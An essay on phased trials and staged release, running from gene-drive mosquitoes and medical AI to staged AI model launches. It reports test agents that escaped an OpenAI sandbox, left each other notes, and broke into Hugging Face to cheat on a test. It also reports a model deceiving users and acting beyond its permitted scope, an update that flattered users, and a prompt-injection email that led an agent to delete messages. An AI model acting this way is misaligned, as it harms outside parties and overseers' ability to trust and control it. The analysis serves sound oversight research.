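Nobody has yet reported releasing an engineered gene-drive organism outdoors. Connolly and colleagues hoped for a first trial of a gene drive against malaria by about 2029. GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) describes a gene-drive mosquito built by scientists in Tanzania. *Malaria control* (November 2026) reports that the research is nearing Africa and that there are questions about who controls its risks and rules.

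In the meantime, developers depend on simulation. *PesTwin* (De Antoni, Iacca and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that follows each insect and matches published results from four genetic systems in laboratory cages. The model can also simulate releases across a landscape, but nobody has field results from a gene drive to compare with those predictions.

The most advanced attempt at phased field testing was in Burkina Faso. Target Malaria, a consortium led from Imperial College London and funded mainly by the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, began working there in 2012. It planned to start with mosquitoes that had no gene drive. In 2019 it released sterile males, the first release of modified mosquitoes in Africa, according to Pulse Live's *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates backed anti malaria project* (2025).

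The next version was a fertile male mosquito that produces almost only sons, again without a gene drive. Two national agencies approved its release in July 2025, and Target Malaria says that an ethics committee and the communities at the field sites also agreed. On August 11 the team released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*).

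A week later the authorities sealed the buildings that held the mosquitoes. The research ministry then announced that all the project's activities in the country would end and its samples would be destroyed, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*. A coalition of local groups had campaigned against the work, calling the technology unpredictable. Target Malaria said it was saddened but respected the decision. The halt also disrupted plans in Uganda, where scientists are working on modified mosquitoes, as Nakkazi (2025) reports in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research*.

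Work with other modified mosquitoes continues. *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announces a study that the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine hopes will inform larger ones.

Burkina Faso's government could still change its mind after the release because the mosquitoes carried no gene drive. Nakkazi reports that the authorities used insecticide on the released males. Any that had already mated would have passed the modification to about half their offspring, with no drive to increase that share. If the mosquitoes had carried a self-sustaining drive, a few dozen survivors might have been enough to spread the modification despite the government's decision.

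### Testing a version that cannot spread

Target Malaria follows a sensible order, testing a version that can't spread before one that can. Devos and colleagues also suggest field-testing a related self-limiting strain to reduce uncertainty before releasing a self-sustaining one.

How much a release without a gene drive shows about the version with one depends on what the two versions share. Releasing sterile males can show how long laboratory-bred insects survive outdoors, how far they fly and whether the team's traps catch them, but not whether a modification stays stable over generations, because sterile males have no descendants. Releasing fertile males without a drive can show that for as long as the modification lasts.

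A split drive most closely resembles an unlimited drive. By counting how many offspring inherit the driven part, researchers could estimate the conversion rate in wild insects, which are more genetically varied than laboratory ones. That rate and the carriers' breeding success give the multiplier *f*(1 + *c*), which estimates how fast an unlimited drive would begin to spread.

Testing the limited version provides much less evidence about later generations. If a mutation that defeats the drive arises once in a million conversions, a trial with 10,000 conversions has a 1% chance of producing it, while a drive spreading through billions of mosquitoes would produce it thousands of times. A local trial also can't show what happens when the drive reaches a related species 1,000 km away.

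The same approach would suit an AI agent that can start other agents. A firm could let its booking agent start sub-agents but prevent those from starting their own, then plant an error in the booking agent and count how many sub-agents adopt it. If the average were above one, errors could multiply once the firm removed the limit. An average below one would be reassuring only if later generations of sub-agents passed on errors at the same rate as the first.

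## Phased trials of medical AI that changes after approval

Makers of medical AI keep updating it, so the version in a clinic may not be the one that researchers tested. People have applied the phases of drug trials to AI most directly in medicine. Park, Jackson and colleagues proposed phases for AI in healthcare in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (2020). Jacqueline You and four colleagues published a scheme for hospitals in *npj Digital Medicine* in February 2025.

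### Four phases for a hospital

The table follows the account of You's scheme by Anbil and Khot (2026), in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*.

| Phase | What the hospital does | Who sees the output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety | Tests the tool on past records, or on current data outside the systems that doctors use | The project team | A language model reads old notes to find patients who could join a drug trial |
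| 2. Efficacy | Feeds it live data, checks its predictions against events, and decides which staff will act on them | The project team and a few clinical staff | A model predicts how many emergency patients the hospital will admit |
| 3. Effectiveness | Uses it in several settings and compares the results with usual care | The clinicians who use it | Software drafts notes from conversations with patients, and doctors edit them |
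| 4. Monitoring | Watches for declining performance, then recalibrates the tool or removes it | Everyone who uses it | Staff study the reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts |

In a drug trial, volunteers take the drug from Phase I onwards. In a phased trial of medical AI, the tool has almost no effect on patients until phase 3, because a hospital can learn a lot from the tool's predictions without acting on them.

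The scheme is voluntary. Anbil and Khot note that American hospitals can use AI they built themselves without FDA certification, so the hospital that wants the tool also decides whether it passes each gate. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, first gave note-drafting software to 20 physicians and checked it for safety and stability. *Mass General Brigham takes ‘clinical trial’ approach to AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the software ran without inventing anything and that the first users' enthusiasm led about 800 clinicians to adopt it. Enthusiasm is a good reason to expect that colleagues will use a tool, but it is weak evidence of how often the tool will make mistakes for them.

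### What shadow mode can show

In shadow mode, which hospitals usually call silent mode, a system runs on live data while staff record its outputs and nobody acts on them. You's scheme relies on it in the first two phases. Shadow mode works well for testing predictions, because the hospital soon finds out what happened to each patient. More than half of US hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside study later found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. A hospital could have measured both figures in shadow mode before any doctor relied on the alerts.

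Shadow mode can also reveal problems with local equipment. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes software that detected diabetic eye disease as accurately as specialists on stored images, then failed in clinics in Thailand. The lighting was poor and the internet connections slow, so the software rejected images or timed out. Running it in shadow mode in those clinics would probably have exposed these problems, but would not have shown what nurses would do when the software rejected a waiting patient's image.

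*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a silent stage for systems that take several steps. The hospital would record which tools the system would have called, which safety checks would have stopped it, and how often its plan differed from the clinicians'.

Testing in shadow mode gets harder as the system does more. Suppose the booking agent picks the 7:10 flight to Lisbon. In live use, the airline might reply that the fare had gone up, and the agent would have to decide what to do next. Shadow mode doesn't test that decision, because the agent never sends the request. Testers can restart the agent at each later step from the point the employee has reached, but they never see it deal with the results of its own mistakes.

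### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could help them and reduce second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The software sent each scan to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas (The ASCO Post, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*).

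The researchers first published a safety analysis of 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups (*Augmentation or erosion?*). The difference in detection was not quite statistically significant, but the analysis was meant to check that detection had not fallen. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that a later analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that radiologists did 44% less reading with AI.

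Detecting more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, since some tumours would never have caused harm. The trial's main endpoint was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, either because the last scan missed them or because they weren't yet visible on it.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
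| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that using AI would not lead to many more interval cancers, and they set the limit in advance at 20% more. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI therefore passed narrowly, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. The comparison is based on about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. A trial with an 80% chance of confirming a difference that small would need more than a million women, and one that measured deaths from breast cancer would also need many more years.

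### How rare such trials are

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, although they classify four of those trials as retrospective in their breakdown. In 28 of the 34, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Only three trials measured outcomes such as deaths, serious illness or hospital readmissions.

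Most of these devices reached the market through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older device may never have had a trial either.

The count is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trial numbers in the FDA's summaries of each device and acknowledge that they may have missed some trials. They seem to have missed MASAI, a Swedish trial of FDA-cleared software, because they list no trial held in a single country outside the United States and only one whose location they could not determine. Even if they had missed nine out of ten trials, three-quarters of the devices would still have none. They also did not compare these devices with devices without AI, so the shortage of trials may not be specific to AI.

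They propose three phases of their own. Makers would test a device on varied past data before clearance, on at least 500 people in ordinary clinical use around the time of clearance, and on at least 2,000 people afterwards, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. A trial of 2,000 would suit common outcomes better than rare ones, since at the Swedish rates about three of 2,000 women would have an interval cancer.

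### Retesting after an update

Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the MASAI trial tested version 1.7.0 of the Transpara software. The last women joined in December 2022, and their two years of follow-up ended in December 2024, the same month version 2.1 became available to clinics. The final results, published in January 2026, described a version that the maker had already replaced.

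Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared the two versions without a new trial. They ran both on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from 2009 to 2018, and they knew which of the women had later developed cancer. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning high risk.

| Examinations scored 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
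|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists had found at screening (737) | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| False alarms by radiologists (3,071) | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |
| All examinations (117,709) | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |

The new version was better overall, but the totals don show how scores changed for individual women. For interval cancers, the two versions look almost identical in total, yet 23 of these cancers rose to a score of 10 in the new version and 24 dropped below it. The new version also gave more scans a 10, so a clinic that gave every such scan a second reading would have about 5% more second readings to do.

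Replaying old scans takes few resources, and it works because the scan stays the same whichever version reads it. But it can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, particularly since the new version would give a 10 to more of their past false alarms. For an agent, a replay has the same weakness as shadow mode. The firm only has a record of how the airline's site responded to the old version, and the new version may click on something else.

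### Agreeing on updates in advance

A maker that significantly changes its device must normally apply to the FDA again. Under a predetermined change control plan, it can get a set of future updates approved along with the device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan has three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a account of how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. The maker can then make each covered change without a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, though some changes still require one.

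For example, a maker of mammography software might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan would specify the test scans and the result the new version must achieve. The regulator approves this test once, and the maker then applies it many times.

Larsen and colleagues' figures show why such a plan needs to allow small declines. If it forbade any decline in any measure, version 2.1 would fail because of one interval cancer, despite flagging 47 more of the cancers found at screening. But small declines can add up over successive updates. If each version may be 2% worse than the one before, the tenth update could leave the device 18% worse than the version the regulator approved. The plan should therefore also compare each new version with the approved one.

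The maker also has to know when its product has changed. Many medical products now depend on a language model that another company runs. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that when the provider updates its model, the product's behaviour can change even if its own code hasn't. Zhou recommends regression tests, which repeat a fixed set of questions over time to catch answers that have got worse.

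### Dynamic deployment

Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, argue that freezing a model before use wastes much of what language models can do. Even a frozen model behaves differently as its users and their questions change. They propose "dynamic deployment", in which the hospital trains, uses and monitors the system all at once. Staff would track measures such as readmissions within 30 days or the time doctors spend on each note, and could respond by retraining the model, switching to another one, rewriting its instructions, retraining its users or giving it new tools.

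The hospital evaluates the whole arrangement, including the users and the way the AI is updated. Rosenthal and colleagues don't think it needs to work out how much each part contributes, as long as patients do better. A hospital could also assign some patients to the changing system and others to ordinary care, which would show whether adopting such a system helps.

That is useful to know, but it reveals little about the version in use today. Suppose the system drafts 600 notes a week and the hospital changes it every week. By the 3/*n* rule, a week without a serious error rules out only error rates above 0.5% for that version. A year without one, covering 31,200 notes, would rule out an average rate above about one in 10,000 across the 52 versions, but the 53rd could be far worse.

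As a precedent, Rosenthal and colleagues cite drug trials in which a statistical model assigns patients to treatments and updates itself after each result. The comparison is limited because the drugs in those trials stay the same and only the choice between them adapts, whereas in dynamic deployment the treatment itself changes. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* warns that an unvalidated update in the middle of a trial may endanger patients, and describes a cycle in which researchers analyse interim results, update the system and validate it again. This is slower than continuous learning, but it gives someone a chance to reject an update.

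Rosenthal and colleagues write that the risks of continual learning may outweigh the benefits in surgical robotics and in fully autonomous systems with no human in the loop. An agent that pays for flights without asking the user is one of these fully autonomous systems.

### Learner plates

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs AI Airlock, a programme to evaluate AI tools in real settings before formal approval. The programme's second round lasted 13 months and ended in May 2026, according to GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026).

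A commission that the regulator had set up went further that September. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes it as writing that current approaches "were largely designed for products that are more static". The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the recommendations. New AI models would start with a limited authorisation, like learner drivers, and clinics would use them under close supervision and tight limits. A model would get a fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in real use. Monitoring would continue for as long as it was in use, and the regulator would get stronger enforcement powers.

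The government has promised a formal response. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the commission, said the real test will be whether the National Health Service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

### Uses that nobody listed

A change control plan suits software that does one job with a checkable answer. It could suit the booking agent too, if the firm used it only for travel. But a general-purpose agent might book a flight on Monday and dispute an invoice on Tuesday. The plan would not trigger a new test, because nobody has updated the agent, even though no one has tested it on invoice disputes.

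Xu and colleagues would deal with this by restricting what an agent can do. Their agent can propose any next step, but separate software allows only "skills" that the hospital has tested and registered, and it requires a clinician's approval for high-risk decisions. Any change to a skill's model, instructions or reference material creates a new version, and staff must identify which other skills depend on it. Skills can be unsafe in combination, for instance because two of them assume different kinds of patients, so each combination needs its own evidence. The paper's nine skills for osteoporosis are a design, not a working system. Because their pathways are fixed, the hospital has to test only the handovers between skills that it permits. But the agent stops whenever a request falls outside the registered skills, which removes much of the reason for having a general-purpose agent.

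The learner-driver model doesn't need such a list, since a driving licence covers roads the examiner has never seen. But a driving test is informative because people who pass it drive much the same way the following week, whereas an agent after a major update is more like a new driver using someone else's licence. Supervision is also easier in a car, where the instructor watches the same road and can brake. In MASAI at least one radiologist read every scan, but an agent can work too fast for anyone to read every step.

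A firm can list an agent's permissions even when it can't list the agent's uses. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI for gallbladder surgery, recommends requiring stronger evidence the closer an AI's output comes to an irreversible surgical action. A firm could similarly require more evidence before giving an agent permission to send money or delete files, whatever the task. This works less well for permissions whose risk depends on the task. An agent allowed to send email could confirm a hotel room or send a patient's records to the wrong address.

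## How AI companies have staged releases, 2019 to 2026

When a hospital tests note-drafting software, a company has already decided to sell it. Developers of general-purpose models make that decision themselves, and since 2019 they have sometimes released a model in steps.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several coherent paragraphs. It came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI at first published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the other three in May, August and November.

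OpenAI wanted to use the intervals between releases to see what people did with the smaller models, and to give outside researchers time to study misuse and build detectors. By November, readers in a Cornell University survey had given the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down. A detector recognised the largest model's output about 95% of the time, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

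Critics replied that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention, and that academics couldn't check its claims about a model they didn't have. The delay also gave OpenAI less time than it had hoped. In August two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the largest model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

OpenAI released all of GPT-2 in stages, though people often remember it as refusing to release the model, and *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) describes it that way. OpenAI never said how much misuse would have led it to withhold the largest version, so the time between releases produced evidence, but there was no stated standard for using it to decide whether to continue. No release could be undone, because anyone could download the model's files and keep them. By contrast, most of the models that American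 companies sell today run on the companies' servers and can be switched off.

### A browser agent for a thousand people

Claude for Chrome, a browser extension from Anthropic, can click, type and fill in forms on sites where its user is logged in, whereas GPT-2 could only write text. Anthropic offered the extension to 1,000 paying subscribers in August 2025, and *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports its failure rates.

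Anthropic worried most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or an email. Before the pilot, its testers staged 123 such attacks based on 29 scenarios, and 23.6% succeeded against an agent with no special defences. In one, the attacker wrote in an email that the mailbox needed clearing for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's messages without asking. New defences cut the success rate to 11.2%. They also cut the rate from 35.7% to zero for four kinds of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields.

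Anthropic limited what the agent could do as well as who could use it. The agent needed approval for each site, asked before buying or publishing anything, and could not use financial sites at all.

Anthropic could hardly have measured these rates from the pilot itself. Suppose each of the 1,000 users sent the agent to 1,000 pages, and one page in a million carried planted instructions. The agent would encounter about one attack in the whole pilot, with a one-in-nine chance of success. Testers have to stage attacks to learn how often they succeed. Real use shows how often an agent encounters attacks. It may also reveal attacks that the testers hadn't imagined, which was Anthropic's stated reason for the pilot.

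Anthropic wanted the success rates much closer to zero before it offered the extension more widely, but it did not name a figure. In November 2025 it opened the extension to everyone on the same subscription plan. It reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against its newest model, and called that a meaningful risk. The test had changed, so the fall from 11.2% to about 1% doesn't measure the improvement exactly. Anthropic gave no count in either announcement of what had gone wrong for the thousand pilot users.

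### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too useful to criminals for general release. It could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

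Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. It said it would make models of this class generally available only after developing safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

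It planned to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous model. The plan resembles Target Malaria's decision to start with mosquitoes that carried no gene drive, and has a similar weakness. Attackers gain less by breaking the safeguards on a weaker model, so they may not try as hard.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that Anthropic had not yet developed the safeguards that a general release would need, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and called its safeguards robust enough. The company had doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so they may have been nearly ready on June 2. But without a published standard that the safeguards had to meet, outsiders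 can't tell what changed that week.

The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor each conversation. When one detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the hacking safeguards removed. Access therefore widened from about 200 organisations to anyone with an account, but with restrictions on what most users could do with the model.

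As a result, the first stage provided little evidence about the second. Glasswing's members were trusted organisations using a model without safeguards for defence, whereas the public would include attackers trying to get past the safeguards. The relevant evidence came from people Anthropic asked to break the safeguards. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

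After 1,000 hours without a success, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours of similar effort. At that limit, a thousand members of the public each trying for an hour a day would find about three a day. Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. To help catch them, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days.

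On June 12, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 was reported to have found. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and access returned on July 1. Fortune (2026) reports that the commerce secretary confirmed the government had relaxed the controls. Anthropic was able to withdraw the model from all its users at once, which OpenAI could not have done with GPT-2.

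### What the outside review found

Some people doubted that Mythos Preview was that dangerous. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that Anthropic had announced a powerful model that others couldn't evaluate. However, the British government's AI Security Institute was able to evaluate it, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

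*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of it. Some people had thought the two models were about equal, partly because some of the tests used an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Glasswing's members received.

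The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners were also searching much harder, with Anthropic funding much of the work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used data-transfer program that several AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

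Anthropic could have answered this question during the first stage by giving a randomly chosen half of the partners its previous model and the same budget for a few weeks. The difference between the groups would have shown what the new model added. Some critical software would have been less well protected during those weeks, which is a real drawback, though a smaller one if the older model is nearly as good at finding flaws.

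### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in steps. In August the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It slowed the release to do more testing. On September 3 it concluded that the model had reached this preset threshold, but released it with stronger protections instead of withholding it. Selected organisations got it first and paying customers were to follow within days, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports.

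The next version did not get through. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it had become worse in two respects:

- **Deception:** it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done.
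- **Scope authorization:** it pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

The second fault comes partly from persistence, which is also a strength. Kobie reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. If the booking agent finds the 7:10 flight full, a lazy version gives up, while an overeager one might log in to a colleague's airline account and take her seat. Testers can't properly judge an agent's persistence by counting finished tasks, because acceptable and unacceptable persistence both raise the count.

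The deception is worse for anyone planning a staged trial, because it corrupts the evidence. If the booking agent reports that it cancelled a hotel room but never contacted the hotel, a firm that relies on the agent's reports will record the task as a success. A small release wouldn't solve this problem unless the firm also checked with the hotels.

Reports differ on how final the decision was. The Associated Press called the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) writes that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it works on the faults.

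GPT-6.2 Astra was in use by mid-November. To show that it had fixed the problem, OpenAI would need to report the scores of all three versions on the same tests of deception and scope, including some tests it had not used during retraining.

### An auditor's questions

An auditor of a drug trial would ask whether the sponsor fixed its thresholds in advance, who saw the data, who could refuse and what others could check.

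| Question | Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a threshold in advance? | A condition in words, with no pass mark | A general policy on deception |
| Who saw the evidence before the decision? | Anthropic, US and British government testers, private testers | OpenAI's researchers; the reports mention nobody else |
| Who could refuse? | Anthropic beforehand; the US government stepped in afterwards | OpenAI |
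| What could others check? | Summaries of the tests, and the public model itself | OpenAI's description of the two faults |

OpenAI adopted its policy in May 2025, just after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, for flattering users and agreeing with almost anything they wrote. It promised to treat behaviour such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure the behaviour exactly and user trials looked good. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 fits that promise. According to Beaumont, Jain told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but he did not define that standard in the statement. If the next model falls just short of the standard, outsiders will be unable to tell whether OpenAI has changed it.

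Published results can also be hard to use when they give only a relative improvement, because a firm can't work out how often the agent will fail. OpenAI reported that on an internal test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes, such as deleting data, 89% less often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the earlier model failed in 10% of cases, the new one fails in about 1%, but if the earlier one failed in half, the new one still fails in more than 5%. Few firms would accept that higher rate from an agent with access to their files.

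On the day of the cancellation, the AI Security Institute also reported a contrary result from outside the company, that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two tests put the model in different situations, so both results can be right. An auditor would want to see both before the release, but the institute's result became public more than three weeks after it.

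### Who sets the pace

OpenAI defended gradual release in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). It argued that developers have to learn from real use because laboratory tests can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system, and that society needs time to adapt. Anthropic had a further reason to release Mythos gradually. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

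The GPT-4o update supports this argument only in part. Public use exposed the flattery within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release. But OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it, and had given their response more weight than the concerns of some of its expert testers, who felt that something was off. OpenAI relied on a convenient measure, as did the doctors who judged heart drugs by whether they suppressed extra beats. A small first stage can't catch a fault if its main measure improves when the fault gets worse.

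Jackson objects to companies deciding alone when a model is safe, because they have strong financial reasons to have the best model on the market. Release schedules give some support to his objection. OpenAI planned GPT-6.1 for the month after GPT-6, which left little time to learn from the first model's use. Anthropic wrote that it had made Fable 5's safeguards overly broad to release the model as soon as possible. Anthropic also staged access for subscribers, including free use until June 22, but that schedule depended on computing capacity.

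The cancellation is evidence on the other side. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He credits the company and doubts the cancellation was a publicity stunt, since investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Still, although this refusal shows that a company can refuse, one case doesn't show that a company will do so when a rival is about to overtake it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it follows a clear and fair process set out in law.

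Agents can also cause harm before release, so a main safety check at release comes late. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face. The agents responsible were in an internal test and had not yet been offered to customers.

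## AI agents that reached outside systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested attacked people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The two best-documented cases happened in July, during tests of hacking ability at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers and governments measure this ability to find out what safeguards a model needs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

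OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI runs this test without the classifiers that block hacking requests in its products, to measure the most a model can do. The agents also lacked two safeguards that OpenAI's commercial agents have, instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews riskier actions. A research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and never intended to release, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved.

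OpenAI intended the tests to run in sandboxes with no direct internet access. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Artifactory could reach the internet, and the agents found ways to get online through it.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–26 | Tried to get out, left notes for one another in Artifactory, and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this |
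| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of Artifactory | Investigated an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and blocked the known routes |
| July 7–9 | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Had resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 10–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
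| July 19–20 | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated a new alert, made the connection to Hugging Face and stopped the test |

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers, so they used passwords that people had accidentally published and exploited flaws in the company's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets and copied four private code repositories. Within 13 hours they went from controlling one of these processes to having administrator access to several groups of machines.

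According to the email company Paubox, Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several passwords and keys, but no tampering with its public models. The agents also misused an account at another company and software belonging to a customer of the cloud-computing firm Modal.

As with the escaped rice and wheat, an outsider noticed first. Hugging Face's staff and AI agents stopped the intrusion, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, and Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later OpenAI realised that its own agents might be responsible. It told Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

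### What a stopping rule would have changed

On June 27 OpenAI knew that agents were using Artifactory to move through its network. A rule requiring a halt after any such activity would have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in. Without one, whoever was on call had to decide whether to stop the test. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The July repairs failed for a different reason. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), but it had repaired the site and not the agents. Some of the agents that built the new message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI's later review also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and taking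 answers they were not supposed to have. Blocking the known routes out could not show that the agents had stopped looking for others. A gate before the restart would have needed evidence about the agents' behaviour as well as the repairs.

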